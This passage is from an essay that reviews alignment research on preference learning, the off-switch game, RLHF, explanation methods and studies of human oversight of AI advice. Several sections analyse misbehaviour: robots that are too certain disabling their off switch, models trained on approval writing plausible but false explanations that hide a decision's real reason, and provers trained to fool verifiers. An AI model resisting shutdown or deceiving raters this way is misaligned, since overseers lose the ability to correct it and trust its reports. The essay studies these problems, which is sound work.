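A sensible account of her is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include such effects and their sizes. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their argument with examples but do not prove it.

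The reversal is more damaging because it needs no such conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the program in any reasonable programming language, so the sensible account of her and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

People nevertheless infer what others want every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine will need some too. Asking a machine's owner what she wants does not remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour that the machine must interpret. Assuming she is sincere is mild, but people's reports of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

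### The doughnut shop

In a 2015 project, Owain Evans tried to use better assumptions about how people make mistakes. According to the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, existing algorithms relied on people planning optimally, which they often fail to do.

Random noise is a poor model of such mistakes because people make them repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If b is positive, the choice formula treats every cigarette as further evidence that she wants to smoke.

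Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases. One is a tendency to discount the future steeply at first and then more gently, so that a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans ahead to avoid the temptation.

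The test case is a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. For each route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting, noise and type of planner. From Alice's route it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner who values the café slightly more than the doughnuts.

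In a further test, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A model without the discounting bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said she preferred the café.

That is 27 people against 23, too close to an even split to show which way people in general lean. (The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, but the standard formula gives about 14 for a sample of 50.) But if people only counted visits, nearly all would have said doughnuts, so the result is decent evidence that many people allow for temptation when they judge what someone wants.

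Evans and colleagues also used the people in the study as the standard for judging the program, because there was no independent record of what the imaginary diner wanted. They list finding an alternative to this standard as a priority. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the program does well when its normative assumptions match ours.

Another weakness of listing biases one by one is that the list may leave out an important one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They suggest assuming instead that people use their limited time and memory fairly well, and deriving the likely mistakes from those limits. A system built this way would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. The assumption is still normative, but it covers many biases at once.

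### A robot that can be wrong about you

Stuart Russell responds to these difficulties by having the machine take its uncertainty into account. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents his proposal as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

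*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to show why uncertainty might make a machine safer. Russell co-wrote the paper, and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund it. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people switching it off even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In the game, the robot is considering an action worth U to a human, who knows the value of U when the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

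Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly, and is strictly better if, by the robot's estimate, the action could be either good or bad.

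The result can fail when the human makes mistakes. If she decides correctly with probability q, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q), or 10q − 4, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, q would have to be above 0.95. In this example the human has to be right more often than the robot expects its own best guess to be, so a robot that is certain will defer only to a human who never errs.

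People would sometimes want a robot not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. The danger is a robot that is just as confident but wrong about what people want.

They also derive the exact condition for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best if and only if

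σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what the action is worth. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

If she follows the choice formula with a negative b, the slope is negative and the condition cannot hold. The robot would then treat a press of the switch as evidence that the action was good. So the argument for deference also depends on people mostly choosing what they want, which observation alone cannot establish.

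Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, and it loses more usefulness the more actions it has to choose from. The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the human wants. If it had one, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and the 2025 paper both treat the game more formally, and the later paper describes the same weakness, that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational.

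### Learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone to demonstrate the behaviour, and few people can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body. They can recognise a good one, though. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare short video clips of what a program was doing. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

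1. The program practises its task and tries to maximise the reward that a neural network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model with the choice formula, fixing b at 1 and adding up the predicted rewards over each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is easy. They trained several reward models at once and asked people mostly about clips on which the models disagreed.

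The method needed little human time, between 30 minutes and 5 hours for each experiment on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the program to nearly match one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although the researchers gave that feedback themselves.

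When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons between clips at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without trying to score, so the rallies went on and on. The reward model had captured part of what people wanted, but the program then moved into situations that the early clips did not cover. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program learns.

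Developers of language models later applied the method to text. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. If the answer includes an explanation, the training rewards explanations that people approve of.

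*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes preference optimisation as a dominant approach to aligning language models, and notes that the training signal dates from when the developers collected the data. The signal does not update while people use the model, so what users want may move away from it, as the program's behaviour moved away from the early comparisons in Pong.

Because b is the same for everyone, this kind of reward model treats whatever people consistently choose as what they want. If labellers reliably prefer longer answers because length looks like effort, the model learns to give longer answers higher rewards. Developers also usually pool comparisons from many people. Suppose 88 of 100 labellers always choose answer A and 12 always choose B. The formula gives a reward gap of 2, the same as for the single owner who chose quiet on 88 per cent of evenings,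 and treats the firm opinion of the 12 as noise.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than noisy data. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference shows that someone ranked one thing above another but not why. Without the reasons, a system has little to guide it in a new kind of choice.

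Preferences also change. A system can perhaps account for people learning more about what they like, but it is harder to say which preferences it should serve when someone has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment. A system that aims to satisfy someone's current preferences might also change them if that is easier than satisfying them.

Some options may be impossible to rank. For example, a person might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, which is different from finding them equally good, but a reward function has to give each a number. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers left a comparison out of the data when a person said she couldn't compare the two clips.

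One proposal is that developers should align a system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would put a user's values ahead of her passing requests, and might refuse to help her harm someone else. The proposal's proponents add that RLHF already works partly in this way, because labellers usually judge responses against a standard, such as how well they follow the instructions, rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy.

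The wording of the question can therefore matter a great deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but that doesn't settle whether developers ought to provide one.

Labellers still need judgement when written standards replace preferences. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm" rarely determines how it should be applied. He draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that the stated principles conflicted or gave no clear guidance in a large share of comparisons between answers, so the labeller, whether a person or another AI model, had to decide. Labellers sometimes disagreed even where the principles favoured the same answer.

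The best reply to the critics is that developers need some record of human judgement whatever target they choose. A developer who wants a model to be a good assistant still has to find out what people think a good assistant would do in particular cases, and comparisons are one way to do that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They object to treating preference data as the goal, but they think machines can use it to learn an approximation of the standards, and they expect an assistant to keep learning what each user prefers.

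I think this reply succeeds, but it brings back the earlier problem. If 88 per cent of labellers call answer A more helpful, the developer has to decide how much of that result reflects the standard of helpfulness and how much reflects error, and can't tell from the labels alone. A label of "better" or "worse" also doesn't show which principle took priority. Razeghi recommends that labellers or the AI system record why they put one principle above another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision.

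## Explanations as a check on learned preferences

A person's choices can be consistent with many different preferences, so a system that learns from them may infer the wrong ones. She could often spot the mistake if she knew what the system had inferred. For example, if the robot vacuum cleaner's app displays the message "Quiet programme, because you prefer quiet to speed," the owner can reply that she only wanted quiet while the baby slept, and the robot can revise its estimate of her preferences.

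In this loop, the explanation gives the person something to correct, and preference learning lets the robot use the correction. This works only if the explanation reports the estimate of the person's preferences that the robot acts on. Otherwise the person corrects a claim that didn't affect the robot's choice, and the estimate that did stays the same.

### Showing an objective by example

A robot can show people its objective through its behavior. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reverses the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that a person watches the robot and infers its reward function. Much of a robot's behavior is uninformative. For example, a self-driving car alone on a highway stays in its lane at the speed limit however it weighs speed against safety. But if it has to merge and another car is in the way, it must either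 cut in front or brake and merge behind it, and a passenger can learn something about its priorities from that choice.

The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from the other car and how hard it accelerates. Huang and colleagues write θ for the weights and model a viewer who updates her beliefs about them with each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(example 1 | θ) · … · P(example n | θ).

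The program then picks, one at a time, the traffic situations that most raise the probability of the true weights. Its choices depend on how the viewer judges whether an example fits a given θ. A perfect reasoner would discard every θ under which another trajectory would have scored higher, and one example was enough to teach her. Real people can't make such fine comparisons. The best of the more realistic models assumed a viewer discards a θ only if it would have produced a trajectory visibly far from the one she saw.

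Huang and colleagues showed the examples to 242 people who passed an attention check and asked them to pick the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new situations. Examples chosen for the realistic viewer taught people better than the one chosen for the perfect reasoner (p = 0.025, where p is the chance of a gap at least that large if the choice made no difference). They did not clearly beat examples chosen at random (p = 0.23). People who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front, and did worse than if they had seen neither. When the program also covered every type of manoeuvre, its examples beat random ones (p = 0.049, uncorrected for the number of comparisons). This is weak evidence that choosing the examples helps, and the evidence that people overgeneralise from a one-sided set was clearer.

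These viewers could not do anything about an objective they disliked. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, add the missing steps. Their robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. Merker and colleagues replace the single b of the choice formula with a number βᵢ for how reliably she attends to each feature i:

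P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ).

Here φᵢ measures feature i along the trajectory, and θᵢ is how much she cares about it. When βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot has to ask her.

1. The program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variation in simulations where the feature did or did not matter, and selects the features that the person most probably neglected.
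3. It fills in a template, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.
4. It learns from all the demonstrations together, relying on the new ones for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

The language model GPT-5.2 played a small part in some of the simulations by first removing features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork.

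Twelve people tried the method on a real arm. When the robot named the neglected feature in one sentence, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, and by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learned so far. Watching the robot was therefore no better than getting no information. The gain from naming the feature was small, however, and part of it may come from the program's extra reliance on that feature, which was justified only when the robot had named one. The message also always named the right feature, so the study did not test how people respond to a wrong one.

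### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested the loop over many rounds of a game where a player commands three robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect gold. The game gives the player a percentage for how important each goal is, but the scouts can't see these percentages. In each round every scout proposes a route, the player accepts or rejects each proposal, and the scouts update their estimate of the percentages.

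The update assumes that the player tends to accept proposals that fit her priorities and that, because she knows the scouts are learning, she tends to choose the replies that will teach them most. Yuan and colleagues divided 135 people into three groups of 45. The scouts learned the same way in every group, and only the explanations differed.

| Group | What came with each proposal | Rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities |
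|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route | 0.2 |
| Brief explanation | A sentence on the main benefit, such as saving time | 0.4 |
| Full explanation | Benefits, costs and the scouts' changing estimate of the priorities | 0.5 |

A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Four goals make six pairs, so, ignoring ties, the scouts ordered about 3.6 pairs correctly without explanations and 4.5 with full ones, compared with 3 by guessing. The gain is modest but good evidence for the loop. The explanations changed only what the players knew, so the scouts must have learned more because the players' replies were more informative.

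The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically reliable on this measure. But in the second half of the game, players who received full explanations judged the scouts' current estimate better than either of the other groups. Players who saw only proposals did not improve at this by the end. The better understanding may have failed to reach the scouts because players could give only three yes-or-no replies per round, which allow just eight combinations. A player who could see that the scouts overrated speed had no way to tell them so directly.

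Trust did not differ between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination. The game also set the players' priorities, so the study did not cover the harder cases for preference learning, in which people are unsure what they want or act against it.

Some later work in this line gives language models a larger role. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which household robots equipped with language models learn people's preferences and apply them to later tasks within physical limits.

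### When the person's picture is wrong

Sometimes the robot's plan is fine and the person has the facts wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as correcting her picture of the task, which they call her model. It covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. A complete explanation is a set of changes after which the robot's plan is the best one available:

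C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

Here π* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the person's model after the changes, C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. The smallest set of changes that meets this condition is the "minimally complete explanation".

Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To take a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot may topple sees no point in tucking. Her model lacks three facts that are in the robot's: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking also lowers the torso. The program starts from her model and searches through possible corrections, all true according to the robot's model, until the robot's plan is the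 best one under the corrected model. Here it is enough to add that moving requires a tucked arm.

A short explanation can stop being valid when the person learns more about the robot's model. In the same example, if she later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, she will think the plan fails. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else she learns about the model.

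An explanation can correct a person's belief about a robot's goal, which matters for safety. Once the vacuum cleaner's owner learns the robot's actual goal, dumping dirt on the carpet makes sense in her model, and she can see that the goal is wrong. The method would still count the explanation as a success, because it only tests whether the plan is best for the robot's actual goal.

Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but they don't develop the idea. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the person more say by letting her ask questions about the plan much like DARPA's "Why not something else?" Her question adds a constraint to the planning problem. The paper also notes that the 2017 method assumes the robot already knows her model. Later researchers devised explanations that work for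 a range of possible models, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes extensions to settings where actions have uncertain results.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up that used a mock search-and-rescue task. In one study, 22 people explained routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Most of those not told to be brief marked every difference between the maps, while most of those told to use as little information as possible gave minimal explanations. In another study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best or merely workable, and those who asked for corrections to their map usually answered correctly.

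Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But none of the routes they saw was unworkable, and whenever the robot gave a complete explanation of its best plan, "best" was the right answer. A participant who believed everything the robot said would therefore have done well. The study shows that people can follow such explanations, but it does not test whether they would catch a bad plan.

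### When approval rewards the wrong reason

The scouts, the robot arm and Fetch all drew their explanations from estimates or models with readable parts. Approval still had some influence on the scouts' explanations, because players rated their satisfaction after each round and the program used the ratings to choose the form and content of later explanations. It could leave out a drawback but not invent a benefit. A language model writes its explanations freely, so if developers train it on a reward model built from people's ratings, approval can shape everything in them.

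Suppose a bank's model makes 100 loan decisions, 30 of which depend on the applicant's postcode, and raters dislike the use of postcodes. Raters approve 50% of honest explanations for those 30 decisions and 80% for the other 70, or 71% overall (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71). They approve 80% of plausible explanations that never mention the postcode, whichever decision is being explained. Training on approval therefore favours the plausible explanations, even though no rater wants to be deceived.

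Raters could reverse this by catching false explanations. If they catch a share c of the 30 false ones and approve none of those, the plausible policy averages 0.80 − 0.24c. This falls below 0.71 once c is above 0.375, so raters would have to catch more than three in eight. That will be hard if they see only the text, because the false explanations are plausible too.

The model could also earn 0.80 without a false explanation by no longer using the postcode, as the raters would want. But if the postcode helps to predict who will repay, and another part of the training rewards accurate predictions, the model loses less reward by changing the explanation than by changing the decision. The false explanation also damages preference learning, because a rater who approves a refusal "because of low income" supplies a label in favour of that refusal, even though she would have objected to the real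 reason.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes this problem in language models as a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. According to the paper, when people have preferences about how a model reaches its answer, reward models favour responses that appear to respect those preferences over responses that openly do not. Training then pushes the language model to exploit this tendency, which makes its explanations less reliable. The remedy in the paper's subtitle is causal attribution, which traces an answer to the inputs that influenced it.

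An OpenAI experiment shows how strong the effect of such pressure can be, though it used solutions to maths problems rather than explanations of decisions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the "prover", to write solutions that a much smaller model, the "verifier", would accept. In one test they rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. The prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent against early versions of a verifier a thousandth of its size.

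### Rewarding explanations for being checkable

Kirchner and colleagues mainly propose rewarding a prover for solutions in which a checker can find the errors. They first trained a prover only to get grade-school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

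Their alternative switches between training the verifier and training the prover. First the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover is trained in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover, for solutions that are incorrect and convincing. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so it learns to resist the tricks that fooled it before.

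Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as the untrained model's, and it solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap known as the "legibility tax". Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

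*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The paper reports more readable solutions with no loss of accuracy, but its assessment of readability was informal, and it leaves tests with people to future work.

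Neither method makes an explanation faithful to the process that produced the answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, distinguishing legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning. This may not matter for a maths problem, since a proof can be valid however the model found it. It matters for the loan, where the complaint is about the reason for the decision, and a well-argued case based on income would hide the postcode's role. The training also needs known correct answers, which nobody has for questions about what a person ought to want.

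*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards faithfulness more directly. The researchers insert a random word or a hint of the user's opinion into a question, then base the reward on how well the explanation's mention of the insertion matches its effect on the answer. In the toy case, such a reward would favour the honest explanations whatever raters thought of them. The researchers report that models can learn to disclose these influences, but one of their findings did not hold for the model Qwen3-8B, and they cannot yet explain why the results vary with the model and set-up. The reward also covers only influences that researchers think to insert.

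### Building systems that reason as people do

Another solution is for the bank's model to use only factors that raters accept. Honest explanations would then also earn 0.80, and deception would gain nothing. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for research on "cognitively-aligned" systems, which reason as their users would if they had enough time and information, and report that reasoning faithfully. They argue that people may refuse to delegate serious decisions to other systems.

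In a pilot survey, 150 people in the United States read about three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. One could not report how it reached its decisions. The other two reported it accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other like a thoughtful, informed person. Most respondents (86.6 per cent) said they could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer the human-like system, but that question was easy to say yes to. Across 16 specific areas, a statistically clear majority preferred it in only five, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference among the systems for tasks like predicting the weather.

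More detailed questions covered self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Over a quarter of participants called it essential that the system decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. Their favourite design was human-like, easy to understand and open to modification, which is close to what the loop requires. The survey measures what people say they want from imaginary systems, and it assumes equal accuracy, which removes the trade-off a hospital or bank would face.

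Keswani and colleagues expect critics to say that human-like systems will be less accurate. They reply that such systems need not be less accurate in principle, and that early attempts have not always lost accuracy. The pneumonia data offer some support, since a model that reasoned like a doctor would not have treated asthma as protective. But such a model would also share doctors' mistakes, and its explanations would sound right to the people who should catch those mistakes. Keswani and colleagues accept that systems that reason in unfamiliar ways can sometimes detect errors people miss.

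It is also hard to find out how people reason. Many existing models assume that people add up weighted factors, but when researchers interviewed people about their decisions, many described rules with thresholds. A person might ignore a patient's age up to 70 and count it heavily after that. A weighted sum could predict most of that person's choices but misrepresent the reasons for them, so a system trained only on choices could imitate the decisions without using the same reasoning.

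Keswani and colleagues therefore want systems to ask people for their reasons and let them edit the resulting model. What people say may conflict with what they do. In one example, a hiring manager says that she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system show her the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decisions. The problem of separating wants from mistakes remains, but the manager makes that judgement herself. Her answer will help only if the system has described its model of her truthfully, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that many current alignment methods offer no way to verify that.

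## Whether explanations help people oversee AI

Even a truthful explanation makes a system safer only if it helps someone act better. To oversee a system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and intervene. The pneumonia model, which rated asthmatic patients as low-risk because hospitals had always given them intensive care, illustrates each of these steps.

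| Step | What an explanation has to supply | The pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sign of the fault that stands out from everything that is in order | Asthma lowers the predicted risk |
| Understand | The real cause, so that people can tell which other cases it affects | Asthmatic patients survived because of the extra care |
| Decide | Grounds for trusting or overruling the system in this case | The prediction assumes care that a patient won't get at home |
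| Intervene | What to change, while there is still time | Delete or redraw the asthma graph before the hospital uses the model |

The asthma graph provided the first item and showed where to make the change, but the doctors had to supply the cause from their own knowledge. Most experiments on explanations involve people with less knowledge and less time, who must accept or reject a program's advice on one case after another.

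### A bathroom worth $350,000

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectation that people notice a model's faults more easily when they can see how it works. In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight. Some saw the weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

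The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, whatever the rest of the apartment was like, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone who could see these weights could in principle have worked out why.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output for a new apartment, so by the usual test of simulatability they understood it. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

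Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment, and the other two experiments support this. When people gave their own estimates before seeing any model, visible weights did no detectable harm. In the last experiment, some people saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the message, but had no detectable effect if they did.

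Visible weights can still help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the weights, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for a weakness and could take as long as they liked, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule were also examining the model itself rather than treating patients.

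### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the program was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and about 75 per cent with the program's help, while the program alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the program is so much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they have understood nothing.

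The group, which included Daniel Weld, therefore chose tasks that people and the program did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw only the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, it highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, and for the logic questions, it gave a short written argument.

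On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the program's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other tasks either. Replacing the program's highlights with ones a person had chosen did not help.

These averages hide two opposite effects. Explanations of the program's answer tended to make people more accurate when the program was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. (On the book reviews they made people more accurate, perhaps because most people found the program's mistakes there easy to spot and learned to rely on it less.)

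Such effects can cancel out in the average. The program was right on 84 per cent of the reviews. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by 1 percentage point on those reviews and lowered it by 5 points on the other 16 per cent, the overall gain would be 0.84 points and the loss 0.80, so average accuracy would barely change. This would be bad for oversight, because people would do worse on the reviews the program got wrong, which are the ones that need a human check.

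Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers when the program's confidence was low. People agreed with the program less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Language models write explanations that are much more fluent than a few highlighted words, but people respond to both in a similar way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that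 longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's own confidence.

Inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but training on people's approval may remove it if raters mark down explanations that contradict themselves.

According to MIT Sloan, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, and found that the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them showed more promise on creative tasks than on decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) notes that about half of the studies in that analysis gave people explanations, and that this did not significantly improve their decisions.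 This result is an average over many kinds of explanation, so some kinds may still help, and it would be useful to know which ones do and when.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check a program's advice, much as they choose whether to make any other effort. In its simplest form, the idea is that checking pays when

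p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the program is wrong, L is what the person loses by accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking, assuming that a check always finds the mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes c small enough. In many earlier experiments it could not, because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated program that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the program's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

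On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50, which are hard work to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. This matches the DARPA programme's overall finding that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough to need them.

The form of the explanation also mattered. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace it square by square. In another version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the true error rate may not be zero.

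People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. The program in this study was wrong slightly more often, one time in four, so checking its answer gained people on average at most 12.5 cents at the higher reward and 0.25 cents at the lower one.

The same formula implies that people will check less as systems improve. If a program is wrong once in a thousand cases, checking is worthwhile only if catching one mistake justifies the effort of more than a thousand checks. This may be why the recruiters put less effort into assessing candidates when their system was more accurate. An organisation that wants them to keep checking has to make checks easier or increase the consequences for those who miss errors.

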